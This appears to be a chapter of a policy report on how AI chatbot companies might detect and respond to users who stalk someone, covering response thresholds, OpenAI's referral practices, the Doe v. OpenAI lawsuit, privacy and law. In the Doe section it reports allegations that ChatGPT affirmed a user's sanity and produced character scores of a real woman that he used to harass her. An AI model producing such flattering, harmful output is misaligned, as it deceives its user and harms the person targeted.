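Slight concern can justify asking the user a question, which barely inconveniences a harmless person. A call to the police can lead to a harmless person losing a job or spending several weeks in custody, so it requires much stronger evidence. There are several responses between these two. The assistant can carry out some in its reply, while the company that runs it has to decide on the others.

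### Nine possible responses

The table lists the responses roughly in order of how much they would burden a user who means no harm. The levels of concern in the last column are suggestions, not research findings.

| Response | Who acts | Cost to a harmless user | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the user's purpose | Assistant | Brief irritation | Low |
| Decline to endorse a grievance | Assistant | Less sympathy than the user hoped for | Low |
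| Refuse help with finding or contacting the target | Assistant | A stalking victim may lose help with safety planning | Low to moderate |
| Suggest support | Assistant | The user may feel patronised | Low to moderate |
| End the chat | Assistant | The user loses the conversation, perhaps while in distress | Moderate |
| Send the conversation to human review | Company | A stranger reads private messages | Moderate |
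| Close the account | Company | The user loses saved work and a service they rely on | High |
| Tell the police | Company | A police visit, an arrest or a prosecution | High, with a danger of serious harm |
| Warn the target | Company, preferably through the police | A damaged reputation, and needless fear for the person warned | High, with a target the company can identify |

Suppose a user asks when his former girlfriend's gym opens. The assistant could ask what he hopes will happen there. If he wants to work out when she isn't there, it can help him. If he says she will finally have to talk to him, he clearly wants to force contact with her. He may lie, but a user who is unsure of his plan may welcome the chance to talk about it.

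The assistant can acknowledge that being ignored hurts without agreeing that the woman is cruel. It should be careful about describing how frightened she must be, because resentful stalkers find the target's suffering encouraging. With a resentful user, it might do better to ask how much time and money the dispute is taking and whether he is losing friends over it. The SRP treats such losses as a separate kind of harm, and he may care about them even if he doesn't care about her.

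An assistant can limit a refusal to one task. For example, if a user wants help writing to someone who has blocked him, the assistant can decline to write the message but still talk about the breakup. Refusing does more harm when the user is a target of stalking who wants to know which evenings to avoid.

Support can come from a clinician, a helpline or a friend. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify when the user might need support. The contact could help an isolated stalker by telling him to stop. But some stalkers persuade other people to help them, so the contact might take his side.

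Human review is the one response that the user normally doesn't notice. It intrudes on privacy and takes staff time, but it doesn't provoke anyone or reveal what the company suspects. When there is time, it makes sense to review a conversation before doing anything the user will see, such as closing the account.

### A rule for deciding when to act

Let *p* be the probability that the user is dangerous, *B* the benefit of acting if he is, and *C* the cost of acting if he isn't. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is better than doing nothing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

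*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The values below are invented. Only the ratio between *B* and *C* matters, so the units are arbitrary.

| Response | Cost if wrong (*C*) | Benefit if right (*B*) | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle reply | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Human review | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Closing the account | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Police report | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Human review has the lowest threshold, although it costs more than a gentle reply, because a reviewer who discovers a real danger can do much more about it. Closing the account has a higher threshold than a police report because, in these values, a ban alone is assumed to do little to protect the target. A company that always tried responses in order of cost, starting with the cheapest, would therefore sometimes choose badly.

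The result depends heavily on the values. The earlier comparison set the benefit of preventing an attack at 100 and the harm of an unnecessary police visit at 1, which gives a threshold of about 1%. Here the harm is set at 50, because a report can also lead to an arrest and a prosecution. Two people who agree that a user has a 10% chance of being violent could still disagree about whether to report him, because they value the outcomes differently.

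In the earlier example of one million users, after reviewers dismissed nine in ten of the wrong violence flags, 31% of the remaining flags were right. That is just below the 33% threshold, so reporting every remaining user would do slightly more harm than good. The company could still report the strongest cases, if reviewers can identify them.

The rule also needs a probability that nobody knows. A "high" rating on a stalking instrument doesn't correspond to a percentage, and neither does a language model's score from 0 to 10. If the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the rule doesn't settle whether to call the police, but it still supports a gentle reply. It is therefore more useful for choosing responses that would do little harm if the concern were mistaken than for choosing those that would do more.

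The rule also ignores time. It compares acting now with never acting, but a company can often find out more before deciding. If a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance of danger, reading another week of messages might change that to 5% or 60%. Waiting is sensible only if little harm can happen in the meantime.

Reporting mostly benefits the target, but the user bears most of the harm if the report is wrong. Adding up the harms and benefits can therefore hide unfairness, for instance if most wrong reports concern people with psychosis or speakers of a particular dialect. A threshold that looks reasonable for one case may also produce thousands of reports, leaving police less time for each and making reporting less useful.

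### OpenAI's threshold before and after Tumbler Ridge

If OpenAI's reviewers find a serious enough violation, the company closes the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police only when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, so it can ban someone for threats or harassment without reporting them.

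OpenAI did this in June 2025 with the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the attack that reviewers had banned the user but had not found "credible and imminent planning". British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

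Under the looser criteria described in O'Leary's letter, OpenAI can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI had started to revise the criteria "several months" before the letter, so the change probably began after the ban but before the shooting. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to work on the criteria with the Canadian government, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and improve its detection of banned users who return.

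According to O'Leary, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. This is plausible, but the company already knew what the user went on to do. A fairer test would be to give reviewers several hundred old accounts that OpenAI had banned for violence, without telling them what happened next, and count how many they would refer under the new criteria. This would also show how many harmless people the looser threshold affects.

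Victims and their families have also sued. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September 2026 to have their cases dismissed. In a separate case about a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

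### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also didn't disclose how many referrals concerned threats to particular people or how many led to charges.

The total is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose it has 200 million users and, as in the earlier invented example, 50 in every million will within a year seriously hurt someone they are stalking. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, which would cover at most 8% of those 10,000 people, even if every referral were correct and concerned stalking.

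But 200 is large compared with the number of urgent requests from governments. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, along with 146 other requests for the content of conversations. Whether the authorities hear about a dangerous user from OpenAI therefore often depends on the company's own threshold.

OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other concerned a farmer in Brazil. Over about two months, he had allegedly told ChatGPT that he planned to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt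 and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The arrest shows that the authorities took the referral seriously, but they would have had good reason to do so whether or not he meant what he wrote.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. These reports would be much more informative if they included the number of referrals that police considered unfounded and the number of attacks by users whom reviewers had cleared.

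OpenAI also plans to intervene more often without involving the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. A pause is less severe than a ban, but a novelist or someone with intrusive thoughts could trigger it by returning to the same violent subject.

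Anthropic's report about the woman in Lee County gives some indication of its threshold. Her messages were explicit enough that they would probably have met OpenAI's test too. A single case this explicit can't show what Anthropic would do about a user who only describes waiting outside someone's office.

### Why an "imminent and credible" test suits stalking poorly

A test of imminent danger works best for a planned attack. The police can prevent the attack if they arrive in time, and a high threshold protects the many users who write angry things they don't mean. Stalking usually harms people without a planned attack. A man who sends a woman fifty messages a week for a year may never plan to hit her, but she may still lose her job, her sleep and her home. A reviewer might not find an imminent risk of violence at any point in that year.

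The test can also miss violence. Assaults by stalkers are usually spontaneous, so the conversation may not contain a plan. OpenAI's looser criteria help mainly when a user has a plan but leaves out the details, and they don't extend the test to serious harm that happens slowly.

Stalking assessors avoid this problem by rating urgency, continued stalking and serious physical harm separately. A company could do the same without reporting more people to the police. It could keep the strict test for police referrals and use a less strict one for human review, refusals and account restrictions when a user is probably stalking someone.

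The decision rule doesn't require imminence either. Suppose ending months of non-violent stalking is worth 40 on the invented scale, compared with 100 for preventing violence, and a mistaken police report does 50 points of harm. Reporting would then be worthwhile if the chance of stalking were above 56%. In the earlier example, up to 86% of stalking flags were correct after review, so the company would report many users who had threatened nobody.

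There are good reasons not to go that far. Many of those users would soon stop anyway. The value of 40 also depends on police acting effectively on a tip about a target who hasn't complained, and they often struggle even when the target has given them evidence. Some targets don't want the police involved, perhaps because they fear retaliation, and a report from a company would take that choice away from them.

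### What Jane Doe alleges

*Doe v. OpenAI* shows how a company might miss stalking while looking for a different danger. The account below consists of allegations from *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint that Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in California on April 9. Doe had not seen the user's chat logs. She relied on documents he sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and his emails to OpenAI, on which he had secretly copied her.

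Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. In July 2025, she urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also used it to write dozens of reports that looked like psychological assessments of her. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

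If this is accurate, ChatGPT failed to give the least burdensome responses in the table. It could have declined to score a real woman's character from one man's account of her. That would have barely inconvenienced a harmless user, and no one would have needed to predict whether the man would become violent.

On August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld the ban the same day after what it called a careful review. The next day it restored the account and apologised. He then complained to OpenAI's safety team about the interruption and included a link to one of the reports about Doe, under her full name. The team replied as if he were having trouble logging in.

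Doe argues that the reinstatement was plainly wrong, and points to the user's later arrest over alleged bomb threats. But the original flag may have been a mistake. The user's files included a claim that sleep apnea caused 400 million asphyxiations in the womb every night, and software might have misread material like this as being about weapons. A reviewer could have correctly dismissed the flag and still overlooked the woman he was harassing, because the flag concerned something else.

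The most alarming evidence is also uncertain. The complaint's introduction says the account that the reviewer restored contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". It later explains that Doe knows these titles from a screenshot he sent her around September 25, almost a month after the review, so they may not have existed in August. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, suggests that the second title probably referred to his medical theory, but nobody has offered an innocent explanation of the first.

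Doe wrote to OpenAI on November 13. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. A support employee replied the next day that her message was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it, but she heard nothing more.

Two days after her message, he left her a strange voicemail accusing her of harming young people. On December 31, he told her in another voicemail that she didn't have much time to avoid prison or walk away "with your legs intact". The same day, he allegedly used ChatGPT to encode a message saying she had disappeared and might not be alive, and sent it to her and her family. Police arrested him in January, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but an April 8 order required his release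 because the state had taken too long to transfer him.

### OpenAI's response and the court's order

OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). It also said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and calms conversations down. It said it suspended the man's account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. This is hard to reconcile with Doe's report in November, unless "the situation" meant the man's coming release.

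On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 about a longer injunction. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he also told the company to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17. This was an emergency order, and he did not decide whether her allegations were true.

Doe had also asked for OpenAI to prevent the man from opening new accounts and to tell her if he tried to return, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). Such an alert could help a target decide whether to stay with a friend or call the police. But using ChatGPT is not in itself a sign of danger, so the alert could also frighten her whenever he used it for something harmless, such as finding a recipe.

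The user wasn't a party to the case, so he had no chance to object to losing his account. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that this raises a free speech problem when a court orders the ban, but not when OpenAI chooses it. A company can therefore act faster than a court, which makes it more important that users can appeal and that a second reviewer reads the appeal carefully.

### The value of a report from the target

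A target can supply much of what an assistant can't see, such as whether she asked the user to stop, whether he has come to her house and how frightened she is. She also names him in her report, so the company no longer has to search millions of conversations for a possible stalker.

For example, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a user is stalking a woman he mentions. The company then receives a detailed report from her, and such a report is 20 times as likely if he is stalking her than if he isn't. The odds rise from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of about 51%. These figures are invented, but even a much less reliable report would justify reading the account again.

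The company can also check part of her story. If she forwards a document that she says he made with ChatGPT, staff can look for it in his account. A match would not prove stalking, since a person may write about someone who has mistreated them. But it would be strong evidence if there was also proof that he sent the document to her employer after she had asked him to stop.

False reports are the main danger. Some stalkers accuse their targets of stalking, and one of them could try to get a woman's account closed and her record of his calls deleted. The company should therefore preserve the data and review the account before closing it over an accusation. It also should not tell the person who made the report what the account contains, because a stalker could file a false report to learn what his target is planning.

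A genuine report also carries a risk for the target. If the company bans a man the day after she reports him, he may guess who complained. Staff could ask her whether she has somewhere safe to go and whether the police are involved, then decide with her when to ban him. An ordinary support desk is poorly suited to this. Doe alleges that OpenAI had a safety flag, the man's own emails and her report by mid-November, but nobody seems to have considered them together. Police make the same mistake when they treat each incident in isolation.

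### Could intervening make things worse?

A ban may anger a user who already feels persecuted. In the 1990s, clinicians at stalking clinics had the impression that legal sanctions deterred many rejected stalkers but tended to inflame resentful ones, which suggests that the reaction depends on motive. The same pattern may not hold for account bans. Losing a chatbot is a much milder penalty than prison, so it might provoke less anger but also deter fewer people.

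Doe's case offers little evidence about bans because the ban lasted only about a day. The man demanded compensation and described himself as falsely accused. Doe claims that the reinstatement emboldened him by confirming that he had been right. If so, OpenAI offended him without restricting him. A short pause while a second person reviews the case would probably be safer than a ban that the company reverses with an apology.

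Banned users can also open another account or switch to a competitor. O'Leary reports that OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account only after the shooter's name became public. If a user can return to the same service unnoticed, moving to a competitor must be at least as easy. The new service would have no record of the earlier flags, and the first company could no longer see the messages of a user it had considered dangerous. Police learned about Darren Zhou's threats because he was still writing to ChatGPT.

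This is a serious objection to relying on bans, but a weaker one to early action in general. It is hard to defend keeping an account open so that the company can watch the user if the assistant is helping him harass someone. By Doe's account, ChatGPT let one man produce far more material about her than he could have written alone. Refusing to write it would have slowed him down even if he had later found another tool. The company could refuse that kind of help and still let him use the assistant for other things.

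Stalking that continues for more than two weeks usually goes on for months, which is another reason to act early. If a user makes unwanted calls after a breakup, a company could respond gently for the first few days, since such calls often stop soon, and send the case to a reviewer if they continue into a third week. Threats, violence or visits to the target's home should override that timetable, since some former partners attack within days of a separation.

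When a user seems dangerous enough to ban for threatening someone, reviewers should decide at the same time whether to refer the user to the police. They may learn nothing more about the user after the ban, so waiting for clearer evidence no longer makes sense. If they decide against a referral, they should record why and keep the relevant messages for a limited period. If the target contacts the company three months later, whoever reads her message can then see what the company already knew.

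## What does the screening cost in privacy, and what does the law allow?

To notice escalation, a company has to keep information about its users, and about targets who never agreed to it, for weeks or months. American and Canadian law let a company give some of that information to the police in an emergency but don't require it to. Bills in Canada and California would make companies interrupt dangerous conversations and publish their policies, but wouldn't require them to report to the police.

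### What tracking escalation requires

Screening for escalation requires the company to keep information from earlier messages, whereas a filter for explicit threats can check each message and discard the result. Suppose a man writes in May that Anna has left him, and in July that he has found her new flat. The second message is alarming only to someone who knows about the first, so the company would have to keep a record of the breakup for two months. It would need similar records on everyone who writes about a painful breakup, because nobody can tell at that point which of them will later try to find a former partner's home.

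The records would also contain guesses about a user's mental health and relationships, because a screen for fixation, jealousy and despair infers things the user may never have said. A mistaken guess could affect how the assistant treats him for months, and he may not know it exists.

If the software flags a user, people read what the user wrote. *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes AutoInvestigator, an internal OpenAI channel set up in 2025 that alerts investigators when a user's activity seems to be getting more frightening. A user who confided in a chatbot because no person was listening may find human review the most intrusive part of the screening.

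Anna has even less control. The record might include her workplace, an illness and her new boyfriend's name, all supplied by a man who may be lying about her. Without an account, she can't delete it through a settings page. Canadian privacy commissioners found in May 2026 that OpenAI had not given everyone an accessible and effective way to see, correct and delete their personal information, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). The commissioners were investigating ChatGPT's training data, not safety records, but a target would face a similar problem.

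If the user is being stalked, the record may contain her safety plan, including the evenings she avoids the gym, the friend she stays with and the evidence she has saved. A data breach could expose it to her stalker.

### Five designs for storing less or more

A company can reduce these costs by choosing what to store. The storage periods below are suggestions, except where they depend on the user.

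| Design | What it stores | For how long | Who can see it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each message alone | Nothing beyond the ordinary chat history | No extra storage | Software | Any pattern over time |
| Count worrying messages | Dates and categories, without names or text | Three months | Software | Whether the user has contacted anyone or only talked about it |
| Write short notes on serious concerns | A few factual sentences | Six months after the last concern | The assistant, and reviewers after a flag | Early signs that looked harmless |
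| Search the saved history after a flag | Chats the user has kept | Until the user deletes them | Reviewers, for flagged accounts only | Deleted chats, and users whom nothing flags |
| Keep a risk profile of every user | Names, relationships, inferred health and past ratings | Years | Reviewers, and police with a warrant | Mainly what users never write |

OpenAI's safety summaries resemble the third design. Short notes and a search after a flag would probably give reviewers most of what they need without keeping a file on every heartbroken user.

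Deleting notes too soon would defeat their purpose. Darren Zhou began writing about his breakup in March and deputies arrested him in May, so notes that expired after 30 days might no longer have included what he first wrote. Six months is a reasonable starting point for a time limit, since that is the rule for deciding that a stalking episode has ended. Keeping notes for years would add less, because recent stalking was a much better guide than earlier stalking in the Toronto study.

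Short storage periods can also destroy evidence that a target needs. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company preserves a user's data for up to 90 days after a valid request from American authorities, and for another 90 if they ask again. Without a request, it might not keep the records. A target who believes her stalker used ChatGPT therefore has a reason to ask the police to contact the company before he deletes his chats.

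### Does monitoring stop people from seeking help?

Someone who fears a police visit may keep violent thoughts to himself, and then nobody can help him with them. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group campaigning against Canada's chatbot bill, predicts that users will censor themselves on subjects such as crime and mental health. His Epoch Times article about the bill gives no measurements of this effect.

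Some evidence comes from therapy, where many American states require therapists to warn or protect people whom their patients threaten. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states before and after they adopted such laws and found that homicides rose by about 5% where the duty was mandatory. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts or avoided treatment, or therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous.

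This is a reason for caution, but not a reliable estimate for chatbots. Homicide rates change for many reasons, and state figures don't record what patients stopped telling their therapists. A user who stops confiding in an assistant may also lose less than a patient would, because the assistant isn't providing treatment. But he is easier to drive away, because he can switch to another chatbot in a minute. A company that feared liability might also close the accounts of troubled users, which would parallel the possible effect on therapists.

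Research on surveillance supports this. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance, so people can evidently become reluctant to read even lawful material. But looking up an encyclopedia article is calmer than writing to a chatbot about a former partner at two in the morning, and some people may write without thinking about who could read their messages. The woman in Lee County allegedly wrote her threats to Claude four months after Zhou's arrest, though she may not have heard about his case.

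An invented example shows who could be harmed if users fear being reported. Suppose that 1,000 users have violent thoughts about a former partner, and 40 of them would assault that person without help. If all 1,000 write openly, the assistant persuades 10% to get effective help, which prevents four assaults and relieves 96 people who would never have hurt anyone. If fear of being reported silences a quarter of each group, one more assault takes place, and 24 more harmless people go without help.

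Reporting could still prevent more assaults than it causes here, since it would need to prevent only two. But most of the people who lose help were never dangerous, and a count of assaults would leave out their loss of help.

Companies could deter fewer of these people by explaining their rules precisely. Someone with intrusive thoughts learns nothing useful from a notice that "we may share your data with the authorities". It would be better to say that the company doesn't report users to the police for describing an unwanted thought, but may report them for stating a plan to kill someone. The company would have to keep that promise, and reviewers would sometimes find it hard to tell an unwanted thought from a plan.

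### What American law permits in an emergency

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars electronic communication services from giving customers' messages to the government. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that a provider may still disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious physical injury and requires disclosure without delay.

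The Act's exception allows a company to report a credible threat but doesn't require it to. Van Dort found no other American law that would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Each company is therefore left to choose its own threshold for reporting.

Like OpenAI's test for referrals, the exception suits a planned attack better than most stalking, so a company could not rely on it to report every probable stalker. It also lets a company disclose the user's chats only to government bodies, not directly to the target, which is another reason to warn her through the police.

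Police who request the content of a user's chats normally need a warrant. OpenAI tells the user about a government demand before complying, unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which notice could be dangerous. This rule doesn't cover referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative, so a user it reports without being asked may be less likely to find out than one whose chats the police request.

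### How a duty would change the incentives

Federal law already requires providers to report child sexual exploitation material to a national clearinghouse, the CyberTipline, once they have actual knowledge of it. According to Van Dort, fines for failing to report can reach $850,000 for the largest providers, but the law doesn't require providers to search for the material.

OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, compared with the 200 or so police referrals in the third quarter. The difference shows how large a compulsory system can become, although the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an abusive image can be illegal in itself, while a sentence about killing someone may be a threat, a joke or part of a novel.

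Van Dort proposes a similar tipline for threats, where independent experts would decide which reports to pass to the police. This would take a difficult decision away from companies that have their own reputations to protect. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told the New York Times that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could make its technology look bad. He wants companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do.

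The tipline would need either a very large staff or very strict rules about which cases to send it. In the earlier hypothetical example, each screening of a service's 100 million users produced about 170,000 stalking flags. Sending all of them to the tipline would create a national collection of private conversations, most of them from harmless people. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that more reports could overwhelm the police.

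A duty could also make evidence harder to use. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, argues that companies required to do police work might become agents of the government. The American constitution forbids unreasonable government searches, so defendants could challenge searches that companies now carry out freely. A law could reduce this risk by requiring companies to report threats they find, but not to search for them, as the child exploitation law does. Companies could then avoid having to report threats by not searching for them.

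### The therapist's duty to protect

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

Her family sued. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who has good reason to believe a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. These might include warning the person or telling the police. Lior writes in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that most American states now recognise some version of this duty.

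Reporting a threat to the police may not be enough to protect the person threatened. In this case, the campus police knew about the threat but Tarasoff did not, so she had no reason to take precautions.

There are good arguments for applying the duty to warn to AI companies. Some users tell a chatbot what they might once have told a therapist, and the company may be the only one that knows of a threat. Lior adds that American AI companies have much weaker confidentiality obligations than therapists, so the duty would conflict less with their other duties. Many companies also have systems that detect alarming conversations, which makes it harder for them to claim they could not have known.

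The legal scholar Ryan Calo is more tentative. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes him as saying "one wonders" whether a therapist's obligation would be appropriate when people use a chatbot as a substitute for a therapist.

A therapist has met the patient, can ask more questions and has clinical training. A company's reviewers usually know less and deal with far more people, so a duty based on what a careful therapist would notice could produce many false reports.

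Another difficulty is identifying the person at risk. Lior points out that violent language in chats often has no clear target. This is less of a problem in stalking cases, because the user's attention is usually on a particular person. But the company may know that person only as "Sarah from the gym". Warning the wrong Sarah would frighten a stranger and expose the user's private life.

Lior favours a narrow duty that would apply only after software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the flag. This would avoid punishing companies for every threat their software misses. But a company might monitor less to avoid learning about threats, a weakness Lior recognises in broader versions of the duty. The duty would therefore work better alongside a separate requirement to maintain a basic review system.

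### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Canada's private-sector privacy law lets companies disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but, like the American rule, doesn't require them to. After the shooting, politicians considered a duty to report. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert, said that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She told 620 CKRM that a baseline law was possible but would need narrow wording, and would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had.

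Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, opposed monitoring on privacy grounds. He compared chatbot conversations to texts, emails and searches, which have no public audience, and warned that companies under pressure to report quickly would report too much. He preferred a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, if they have enough users. Sookman (2026) explains that when a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure another person, the service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a human.

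The bill would not require companies to report serious risks to the police. They would have to publish any procedure they have for reporting such risks and say how often they use it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. This is close to the transparency Geist wanted. Neilson objects that large penalties and unclear duties would still push companies to report harmless users. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) puts the maximum fine for an offence at 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

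Supporters and critics disagree about how much monitoring the bill requires. In *Bill C-34 at a glance*, another law firm, Osler, says the bill imposes no general duty to search for harmful content. Neilson replies that a service can't interrupt every dangerous conversation without checking all of them. He is probably right that software would have to scan each message, but it could do so without storing the result or showing it to anyone. Because the interruption rule applies to a stated intention, a company could comply without tracking users over time, but the rule would also miss most stalking.

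The bill is not yet law. On December 5, 2026, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Even after the bill passes, the new regulator may need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules, according to a government estimate that an opposition MP cited in Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

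### Two European laws that pull in different directions

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services (services that store information for their users) to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as those that already have. The article doesn't require the threat to be imminent, so it could cover a stalker who has made serious threats but set no date.

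It is less clear whether a chatbot is a hosting service. A saved chat history looks like stored information, but most of the Act concerns platforms that carry what users publish. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that some of its services are covered. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. If a chatbot does count as a hosting service, the company running it would have to report what it discovers but would not have to search every chat.

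The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the records that would make discovery easier. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data and must not keep the data longer than necessary. The rules are stricter for data about health or sex life, which could include a note that a user seems suicidal or is obsessed with a former lover. People also have rights against important decisions made by software alone, which is a reason to have a person decide on a ban.

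These rights belong to the target too. The GDPR generally requires a company to tell people when it gets their data from someone else, with exceptions, for example where telling them would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. Contacting everyone a user mentions would be absurd, and might reveal to an abuser that his partner had been asking for help. A sensible company would rely on the exceptions and store as little about the target as possible.

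### American state bills

State laws on chatbots have focused on self-harm. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and New York's requires crisis resources for users who want to harm themselves, according to ABA Journal. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the provisions of state and federal chatbot legislation, as of February, into six groups, none of which is about reports to the police.

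California's Assembly Bill 1988 would go further by covering harm to others. Under the procedure described in *AB 1988* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), a chatbot would warn the user and suggest human support after a first credible statement of intent to harm somebody. After a second statement within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a human moderator had read the statements in context and recorded a decision. The moderator could end the pause, close the account or notify the authorities.

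This would guarantee a human review, which many stalking cases need, but the 72-hour window is too short. A user who threatened his former girlfriend every Sunday for two months would get eight warnings and no review. The bill sensibly forbids companies from describing the pause as a punishment or telling the user how risky they think he is, since either might make a resentful stalker angrier.

| Law or proposal | Must the company tell the police about a threat? | Status |
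|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | No, but it may in an emergency | In force since 1986 |
| California's companion chatbot law | No | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California AB 1988 | No, but a moderator may | In its first Assembly committee on April 16, 2026 |
| Canada's private-sector privacy law | No, but it may in an emergency | In force |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | No, but it must publish its procedure and how often it uses it | In committee on December 5, 2026 |
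| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Yes, if it is a hosting service and suspects a crime threatening life or safety | In force; its application to chatbots is uncertain |

Florida may take another approach. On September 8, 2026, its attorney general called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, according to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026). The penalties would cover what a chatbot does, such as helping a stalker write threats, but not a company's failure to report the stalker.

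### Safeguards for users and targets

Critics of the Canadian bill want companies to justify their safety measures as well as describe them. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked the committee in November to require assessments of how those measures affect privacy and free expression, and whether the effect is proportionate. It also wants a more independent regulator that gives written reasons for its decisions (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). A company that screens for stalking would then have to explain, for example, why it needed six months of notes when three might be enough.

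Publishing the criteria for reporting users to the police would let users know what could get them reported, but a careful stalker could also learn what not to write. The company could publish its general rules, the number of reports it makes and its error rates, and keep the exact signals secret.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law that three American advocacy groups published in January 2026. It would require the government to get a wiretap warrant before compelling a company to hand over chats. Companies would have to publish safety data every month and could not tell users that their chats were confidential. Users could download their chats at any time, which would help a stalking target collect evidence. The bill doesn't clearly give her a right to see safety notes about her.

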